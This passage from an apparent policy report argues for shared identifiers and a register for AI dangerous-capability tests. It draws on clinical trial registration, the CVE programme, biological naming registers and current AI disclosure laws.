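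Zarin and colleagues also looked at how companies named what they were testing. The law required an entry for the treatment but did not say how informative it had to be, and some companies wrote only "investigational drug" or something similar. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 records had a vague entry. By October, Merck had added a drug name to 94 of them and a company serial number to another 25, and only one of its 184 records was still vague. The journals had made clear they would not accept uninformative entries. But GlaxoSmithKline still had vague entries in 21% of its records and Pfizer in 11%.

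Compliance was even weaker where the registry left a field optional. In 76% of their new records, companies gave the main outcome they would measure, but Novartis did so in only 8 of 239. The policy also did not reach every trial. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites later studies in which 28% of trials in ten leading journals, and 39% of a wider sample of published trials, appeared to be unregistered.

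This policy worked mainly because researchers need journals to publish their trials. Naming rules for AI tests have no similar means of enforcement, because developers publish their own system cards, which no editor can reject.

### Requests that nobody checks

A journal that asks for compliance without checking gets much less. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal research should report, and many journals endorse them. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors for a completed checklist helps. The researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE either to normal handling or to a request for the checklist, in which authors had to give the page where they covered each item. Reviewers who did not know each paper's group then assessed the 672 papers that the journal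 accepted.

No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items under normal handling and 39.5% with the checklist, roughly the difference between 14 and 15 items out of 38. Only one item improved significantly. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. The median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office also rose, from six days to nine.

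The email told authors that their paper could not advance without the checklist, but the journal passed the paper on even if they ignored a second request. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers, so authors could claim without risk that they had reported something they hadn't.

The trial may understate how well authors would comply with a naming rule. Full compliance with 38 items is demanding, while a naming rule might require only a single line. The one item that improved was a factual detail authors could easily add, and a test's identifier is even easier to add.

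Firmer editorial policies have done better. From May 2013, Nature's journals required authors to complete a different checklist when revising a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 223 articles from before the change with 225 from after it, and with matched articles from other journals. Hair and colleagues describe the resulting improvement as significant. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, which scores papers automatically, found that Nature's average rose by nearly two points within a few years of its push for rigour. PNAS published several reports calling for more rigour, but its average barely moved, from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the journals may have contributed.

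Identifying antibodies was one of the practices that improved a little in Nature's papers, and it poses a naming problem much like the one with AI tests. Laboratories buy antibodies from many suppliers, and a paper may give too little detail for readers to tell which one its authors used. Vasilevsky and colleagues reported in 2013 that readers could not uniquely identify 54% of the antibodies, organisms and other resources in a sample of biomedical papers. The remedy was the research resource identifier (RRID), a code that authors print beside the name of an antibody, a strain of animal or a piece of software.

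In February 2014, more than 25 journals began asking authors to add Research Resource Identifiers (RRIDs) to their papers. Bandrowski and colleagues later reviewed the pilot and found that authors generally chose the right code, and that readers could identify resources far more often. But the review counted only a little over 300 papers with RRIDs. Journals of that size and number publish thousands of papers a year, so most authors who could have added a code probably didn't. The pilot suggests that people who agree to use identifiers can use them accurately, and that the harder part is getting them to agree. RRIDs come from established databases, so the pilot doesn't show how well authors would manage without any registry.

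### The boycott of Raymond Hoser's names

Zoologists have shown that a community can sometimes uphold a rule by agreement alone. Raymond Hoser, an Australian reptile handler, has named hundreds of reptile groups and species, many in a journal he publishes himself. Other herpetologists objected that he offered little or no evidence for most of these groups and species. But zoology's priority rule applies regardless of the quality of the science, so his names could have displaced names other researchers wanted to use.

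In 2013 a group of herpetologists asked their colleagues to ignore these names and, where necessary, to publish new ones for the same animals. They call African spitting cobras *Afronaja*, for example, instead of Hoser's *Spracklandus*. In a 2021 review, Wüster and colleagues found 59 cases in which researchers had replaced a disputed name, 1,087 uses of the replacements, and one case in which someone had chosen the boycotted name instead. Leaders of the boycott did the counting, but bias is unlikely to change the conclusion when the ratio is about a thousand to one.

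Hoser had asked the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature to confirm that *Spracklandus* and his journal met the code's requirements. In its 2021 ruling, the Commission declined to confirm this but did not suppress the names. It also declined to make its code of ethics a formal ground for deciding cases. This left zoologists to settle the matter by their own usage, which they had largely done already.

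The herpetologists' situation resembled that of the ten organisations in the first example. They needed a common name for each animal, they gave up little by following the boycott, and hardly anyone except Hoser stood to gain from using his names. Journal editors who supported the boycott could also turn away papers that ignored it, so authors may have felt some pressure. Evaluators could use the same method against a company that tried to claim names by printing them first, but a majority could just as easily use it to ignore sound work by an unpopular outsider. The method is also limited to rejecting names, so it can't make a developer reveal which test produced a score.

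### What AI developers have done voluntarily

Developers report few details when nobody requires them. Across 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, Reuel and colleagues found that developers' records included 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% in outside parties' records.

Some of that gap may come from how the scores reached the collection. Reuel and colleagues import many results directly from harnesses such as HELM and Inspect, which can log settings automatically. A person who copies a developer's score from a system card may miss a setting printed on another page. If so, better software could improve reporting, and harnesses that printed a test's identifier with every result would spare developers most of the work of adopting identifiers. Independent reporting alone doesn't produce good records either. For agentic tests, every result in the collection lacked the fields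 for the evaluation plan and limits, whoever reported it.

Reed and colleagues scored three of the most detailed safety reports of spring 2025 against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, they met 16 of the 23 criteria, fully or in part. None met the other seven, which include giving an example question and describing elicitation in full. Individual evaluations met far fewer criteria. The best-documented one in the o3 report met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

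STREAM came out after all three reports, so these figures show what developers did before the standard existed. Nobody appears to have published the same count for the 2026 system cards, and without one there is no way to tell whether STREAM has changed anything. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

In one of their examples, a missing explanation may have hidden a real improvement in a dangerous ability. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had used an early set of questions in an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models under its recommended rule, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so this was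 hardly an attempt to mislead. In the same report, OpenAI explained how it had changed ProtocolQA. Developers may often leave out such details because they haven't thought of them, and a simple rule could fix that.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, listed what eight developers had disclosed about their tests. The list includes another name for SecureBio's virology questions, "VMQA", which Google DeepMind uses. Meta disclosed that it had tested whether its models could help with chemical and biological weapons but did not say how, and the institute found no mention of biological tests for the DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba models. Naming rules do not help when a developer never publishes its results. The gap is wider for AI agents. The makers of 25 out of 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, according to the University of Cambridge's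 *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

Developers have a mixed record on broader promises too. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting the results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%.

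A company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have scored zero on that indicator, so the figures may understate compliance. They may also overstate what the commitments achieved, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The commitments were worded so vaguely that two independent scorers agreed on only 75.6% of the ratings. Compliance with a naming rule is easier to check, because a reader can see at once whether an identifier is on the page.

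Some companies don't keep voluntary commitments even when anyone can check whether they have. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the 12 that had, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

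Companies can also withdraw their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The coordination example predicts this when acting alone is burdensome. Printing an identifier is a far smaller burden than pausing development, so a promise to print one should be easier to keep.

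The institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In the same article, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says he believes the index is already influencing discussions inside companies, because five of the nine companies answered the latest survey after almost no interest at first. Answering a survey is a small concession, but it suggests that companies dislike being seen to ignore a public comparison. Evaluation Cards puts less pressure on them because Reuel and colleagues chose to show what a report omits without grading or ranking it.

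### Who could act as gatekeeper

The medical journals controlled publication, which researchers wanted. They checked whether researchers had complied, and enough journals acted together to make evasion difficult. Four groups have at least some of this power over AI developers. None appears to require identifiers for dangerous-capability tests yet, so the suggestions below are inferences from the medical case.

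**Test makers** have the most direct control, at least over private tests. SecureBio could require any developer that receives its virology questions to publish the test's name, version, question set and identifier with any score. SecureBio knows who has the questions and could check a system card in minutes. If a developer broke the agreement, SecureBio could withhold the next edition. But SecureBio wants developers to test for biological risks, and withholding the questions could leave the public less safe. A milder condition would let SecureBio publish a correction using its own name for the test.

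Makers of public tests have less control. Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, a common open licence, requires anyone who shares an altered copy of a work to credit its maker and indicate that they changed it. A developer that alters a test, runs it privately and publishes only a score hasn't shared a copy, so these conditions don't apply. The maker could write a licence that covers published scores, but some users would avoid a test with unusual terms, and anyone could still use copies already released under the old licence.

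**Conferences** are the closest equivalent to the medical journals, because researchers want their benchmark papers accepted. Organisers could require authors to search for earlier uses of a name, deposit a reference copy and print its identifier. Such a search might have prevented a second benchmark from being named CVE-Bench. The request would be familiar, since machine-learning researchers already use reproducibility checklists. But the ARRIVE trial suggests that it will do little unless a reviewer or a program checks the answers. A program could easily confirm that the identifier matches the deposited files. Conferences do not control system cards, but they could require papers that quote a developer's score to give its full designation or state which parts are missing.

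**Evaluators** could specify test names in the agreements under which they test a model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators may publish independently after the developer has reviewed and possibly redacted their text, while the developer publishes its own summary of their findings. The same test can then appear under two names within days. An agreement could require both documents to use the evaluator's name and identifier for the test, and could exempt these from redaction unless they reveal something dangerous. Evaluators are in a weak position to insist on this because they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. An evaluator that made difficult demands might be replaced by another, so evaluators would do better to agree on a standard clause.

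Large customers have leverage because developers want their money. A bank buying access to a model could ask for a list of the cybersecurity tests behind the developer's safety claims, with an identifier for each. Its security staff have a practical reason to know whether two suppliers used the same test. The bank has less reason to ask about virology, where the harm would fall on people outside the contract. The contract should ask for a public list, because a developer might otherwise answer privately, which would help only the bank.

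Databases and leaderboards could refuse scores without identifiers, but they depend on developers' results more than developers depend on them. Evaluation Cards would lose most of its collection if it rejected incomplete records. It could accept those records but leave scores without identifiers out of its comparisons, which would give developers a reason to supply them.

Evaluators can also start without using any leverage. SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and AISI all write their own tests and publish the results. In the worked example, four organisations starting together are enough to make adoption worthwhile for the rest. The real costs and benefits are unknown, and four evaluators may not persuade a developer that prefers its own labels. But each evaluator could print an identifier beside every test in its next report without asking permission, and developers quoting the report could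 copy those identifiers.

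## When a shared register is worth having

Even if evaluators and developers print identifiers, a reader who finds one in a system card still has to find out where the test is described, whether a newer edition exists, and whether somebody else has given the same test another identifier. A shared register puts that information in one place. It can be anything from a list kept by volunteers to a staffed office. A register that does more costs more to run, and its failure would cause more damage.

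| Arrangement | Unique identifiers | Finding a test | Disputes over names | Cost | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No register | Makers use prefixes or hashes | Readers search reports one by one | Readers apply the priority rule themselves | Almost nothing | A maker's website closes and its descriptions disappear |
| Several lists that copy one another | Makers use prefixes or hashes; each list can refuse duplicates | One search finds most tests | A list can record a dispute but not end it | Volunteers' time | The lists drift apart |
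| Many issuers under common rules | Each issuer has its own supply of numbers | One search | Issuers pass disputes up to a senior body | Paid staff and shared software | The senior body |
| One central office | The office issues every identifier | One search | The office decides | Highest, and every maker waits in one queue | The office or its funding |

### Twelve names for one flaw

CVE, the public list of software flaws, began with one office issuing the numbers and now has many issuers. Before it opened in 1999, each security company named flaws in its own way. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists twelve names that organisations used in 1998 for a single flaw in phf, a web phone book. BindView called it "#107–cgi-phf", and the mailing list Bugtraq called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family".

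Mann and Christey (1999) set out the founding proposal in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, while trying to combine their employer MITRE's own security tools. When they searched for flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files, one scanner had 13 checks, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4, and nobody could easily tell how many different flaws there were. Translating between every pair of *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, but matching each database to one common list takes only *n*. Twelve organisations would need 66 mappings without a common list and 12 with one. Three organisations would need three either way, so a common list starts to save work with the fourth.

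Mann and Christey wanted each entry to contain only a unique name and a description that distinguished the flaw from others. Any further field would have given companies more to disagree about. They expected that a neutral authority might eventually have to settle conflicts, because information about flaws, unlike the names of animals, is often tied to commercial interests. Information about AI evaluations is often tied to commercial interests too.

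MITRE opened the CVE list of software flaws in September 1999 with 321 entries. Its analysts grouped reports of the same flaw, and a board of companies and research organisations voted on each proposed entry. Older records proved much harder to process. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations submitted about 8,400 of them. By 2002, MITRE had discarded 2,500 as duplicates or as not being flaws, and had set aside 1,100 for further study. Another 3,900, or 46%, were waiting for more information from their sources, usually because they were vague or lacked references. The remaining 900 produced 563 proposed entries. While the analysts worked on these older records, a backlog of new flaws built up. AI evaluators who start a register would do better to list new tests first and gradually add those in old system cards.

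CVE later delegated most of the numbering. Hundreds of organisations now act as numbering authorities, each for a defined area, such as Microsoft for flaws in its own products. MITRE originally gave each authority a block of unused numbers, so authorities could work at the same time without issuing the same number. Two authorities can still give different numbers to the same flaw, and somebody then has to withdraw one.

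An authority can also reserve a number before announcing a flaw and include it in the announcement. MITRE's numbering of computer viruses failed partly because the numbers arrived after people needed them. CVE avoids this problem when companies reserve numbers in time.

### The contract scare of April 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays MITRE to run CVE. In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that its contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million and reports that CISA used an option to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026. According to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025), members of CVE's board had meanwhile announced a nonprofit that was ready to take over.

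CISA later maintained that there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue" that it resolved before the contract lapsed. Even if that is right, a routine administrative failure could have interrupted a service that security teams around the world rely on. Existing numbers would have survived, because they appear in many tools and anyone can download the records, but new numbers and corrections were at risk. A hurried succession could also have left MITRE and the nonprofit issuing the same numbers for different flaws, so a register should settle in advance who would replace its operator.

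The programme's funding has become more secure since then. Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry. Her sources believe that CVE is now a protected line in CISA's budget. According to longform.social, the board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March".

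Europe has also taken on a larger role. According to Bada's *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supervised twenty organisations in the programme by August 2026, including eight it had taken over from MITRE. On 3 December it announced that it had joined CISA and MITRE at the top level. Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program* explains that ENISA will recruit and train numbering authorities, apply the common rules and coordinate dispute resolution. Existing European authorities can choose whether to move under its supervision.

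The EU has run its own database of security flaws since May 2025, with its own identifiers cross-referenced to CVE numbers. A second register is a useful backup, but it gives many flaws a second identifier, and somebody has to keep the two lists matched.

American politicians have considered giving the programme a firmer legal basis. In June, DiMolfetta reported on a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). In August, officials warned against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). The Senate had not begun debating the bill by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

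The growing number of flaws may now be a bigger problem than funding. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries by 18 September, partly because AI models find flaws so quickly. Delegating the assignment of numbers has shortened the central queue but made the service uneven. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), the co-founder of one numbering authority says some flaws get a number almost immediately while others wait weeks or months, depending on who assigns it.

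### Registers for fungi and animals

CVE was not built on an older naming system, but mycologists added their register to a priority rule they had followed for generations. Since 1 January 2013, a new fungal name has been valid only if the work that introduces it includes an identifier from a recognised repository. The author gets the identifier by entering the name and supporting details in the repository before publication.

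Priority between competing names still depends on the date of publication, not on the repository. Authors cannot claim a good name by registering it without publishing it. Three repositories, in the Netherlands, Britain and China, can issue registration numbers, so mycologists could use the others if one closed.

When registration is compulsory, a small mistake can invalidate a name. If an author publishes a new name for a fungus without its registration number, the name has no formal standing, however good the science. At first, printing the wrong number could also invalidate the name, but in 2018 mycologists changed the rules to let authors correct it.

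Zoologists chose a milder rule for ZooBank, the ICZN's online register, which opened in 2008. Since 2012, they have had to register an electronic work before publishing it, and the work must show that they did so. The entry must also name an archive, other than the publisher, that is meant to preserve the work. Printed works need no registration, so a name missing from ZooBank may already be taken. Mycologists can at least expect to find every valid fungal name from 2013 onwards in a repository.

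Evaluators could adopt either approach for AI tests, though both are inferences. Under the fungal version, a test's name would have no priority until the test appeared in a register. This would make searches more reliable, but a careful maker could lose its claim to a name over missing paperwork. It would do little to stop a developer from printing its own heading above somebody else's test, because that developer isn't seeking priority. Until conferences or test makers are willing to enforce registration, a register would be more useful as evidence of when a name appeared than as a condition for keeping it.

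### Two partial registers for AI tests

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a collection of example tests for AISI's Inspect harness and grew to more than 120 tests in one shared code base. The tests conflicted because they needed different versions of the same supporting software, and checking every submission thoroughly became too slow. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that, because of these problems, contributors have since 8 May 2026 kept a new test's code in their own repository and submitted a short file that points to it.

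A test must use Inspect, mark its tasks in the standard way, include a packaging file and pin any outside material to a fixed version. Pinning matters for names because it keeps a question file from changing unnoticed, which is part of what a reference copy does. Quality checks are minimal for now, and most inform users without blocking a submission.

The collection includes public dangerous-capability tests such as Cybench, WMDP and the CVE-Bench on exploiting flaws. It is less suitable for VCT and other tests with secret questions, because it exists to help people download and run tests. None of its four published requirements concerns names, so if Wang, Liu and Xiao submitted their software-repair test as "CVE-Bench" too, the requirements would not help anyone decide between the two.

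*Every Eval Ever* collects results instead of tests. Its format can describe a private dataset, so a contributor could record a VCT score without revealing any questions. In practice, it contains little about dangerous capabilities. None of its 25 most frequently reported benchmarks tests for them, and the 25th has 528 runs. Its support for tests with images, such as VCT, is also weaker. Anyone can contribute, but one website, alphaXiv, provided 71% of the runs.

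Volunteers govern the project in three roles. Contributors submit records and software, community reviewers comment on proposals in their own fields, and core maintainers have the final say. Maintainers try to reach consensus on changes to the format. If they can't, they record a majority decision along with the objections. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* compares the project's controls, including its ban on editing accepted records, to Wikipedia's.

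The project's developers also proposed a procedure for disputes, though none had arisen when they described it. In their example, a contributor copies a score from a leaderboard, and the makers of the tested agent object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the score, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the makers to submit a new result. They would not decide which of two sound runs was correct.

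That policy is sensible for scores, because both runs happened and readers can examine both, but it doesn't settle a dispute over a name. Contributors choose a short codename for the folder that holds a benchmark's results. Two folders can't have the same name, so the second CVE-Bench would need a different codename, but someone could put its scores in the first benchmark's folder by mistake. The automatic checks look for missing files, formatting errors and likely duplicates, but they don't compare the tests themselves.

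A useful register could combine features of both projects. The entry for Sluice might be a short file like this:

```
identifier: university/sluice
version: 1.0.1
content: 1f7a7a47…
description: break into the control system of a simulated water plant
questions: public
status: superseded by 2.0.0
last checked: 2026-12-01
```

For a secret test, the third line would contain a salted hash. The university group would maintain its own entry, and several organisations would keep copies of the whole list. A volunteer would check only that the identifier was new and that the description distinguished the test from others. If two makers claimed the same name, the list would show both claims and their dates, and readers could apply the priority rule. This design is inferred from the Inspect Evals Register and the original plan for CVE.

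A shared list would be worth having now, since many more than three organisations publish these tests under their own names. A central office is harder to justify. It would mainly add a way to settle disputes, and clear naming conflicts like the one over CVE-Bench seem rare so far, although nobody has counted them. The case for an office would be much stronger if such conflicts became common, or if governments attached legal consequences to particular tests.

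### Misuse, neglect and the single evaluator

An attacker could use a public list of dangerous-capability tests to learn which abilities worry experts, and a developer could misuse it by collecting the questions and training a model on them.

The security risk is real but small if the register contains only short descriptions. CVE publishes details of actual flaws, which are more useful to an attacker than the name of a test. Authorities can reserve a CVE number while a flaw is still secret, and by 2002 they were reserving 10 to 20 a month, according to Martin and colleagues. A test's maker could likewise register an identifier with a vague description, such as "biology, 60 questions", if anything more specific would be risky. SecureBio already publishes fuller descriptions of its tests than a register would need, and it keeps overtly hazardous material out of VCT.

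Training on the questions is a bigger concern for public tests, because benchmarks typically keep the same questions year after year, as IBM Research notes. A register would make public question sets a little easier to find, but it could also help developers avoid them. Some test makers put a "canary" in their files, a unique string that lets a developer recognise the files and remove them from its training data, and a register could list every canary in one place. This is another inference, and the list would help only with developers that want honest test results.

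Registers also go out of date. Software can't fill in the status field in Evaluation Cards automatically, so it stays empty unless a developer completes it. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation specified in their scheme. A register that required as much documentation would probably end up mostly empty.

Short entries are easier to keep current, and the number of tests is manageable. CVE added 67,000 entries in 2026 by 18 September, or about 257 a day. At that rate, it could add all 635 benchmarks in Evaluation Cards in about two and a half days. A "last checked" date would help readers spot neglected entries. Readers could still use an old entry to find which test an identifier referred to, though its status line might be wrong.

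The best argument against a register is that readers could rely on a single evaluator and would need to know only the names it uses. For someone who just wants to compare leading models on virology, SecureBio's dashboard already works better than a register could.

But two results may not be comparable even when the evaluator, the prompts and the evaluation's name are the same. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts and measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and answers harmless ones. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4's result included the effect of OpenAI's safety filters, which were off for the checkpoint, so SecureBio couldn't draw a clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests after release. A register would not have solved this either, but a full designation would have made the difference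 visible to anyone who copied only the scores.

Specialists such as SecureBio and Irregular cover different risks, and developers will keep running their own tests because they need results during training, long before an outsider gets access. Relying on one evaluator would also create a single point of failure, since a developer could refuse it access or an error in its answer key could affect every model's score. A common evaluator reduces the need for shared names in its own field, but it doesn't help readers connect its results with those of other evaluators.

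### What the law asks developers to disclose

Of the main legal instruments, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a full designation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that may pose a systemic risk. The report must describe the tests and tasks, how the developer scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human baselines where these exist, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

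Those details would often let an official recognise a test under an unfamiliar heading. But the code doesn't require a shared identifier, and the public may see only a summary with sensitive parts removed. The AI Office could ask for identifiers in these reports and keep a register of the tests they describe. A confidential register would still help its staff, and the office could publish the names and identifiers without the scores. The AI Act gives some support for this, because it requires providers of such models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools.

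California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could probably comply by stating that it had tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and found the risk acceptable, without naming any test. It may also redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety. However, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they take account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body adopted a naming rule, developers would have a reason to address it in their frameworks, though not necessarily a duty to follow it.

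The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record the specific tests they used and the results, in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and appear to have removed that duty. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a register of large developers, but not of their tests.

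Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and doesn't appear to require identifiers either. From 2028, however, large developers will need an annual independent audit. To check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, an auditor has to know which tests the developer ran and whether any test that kept its name has changed since last year. Audit firms could ask for a full designation and a content identifier as part of their ordinary evidence, without a change in the law.
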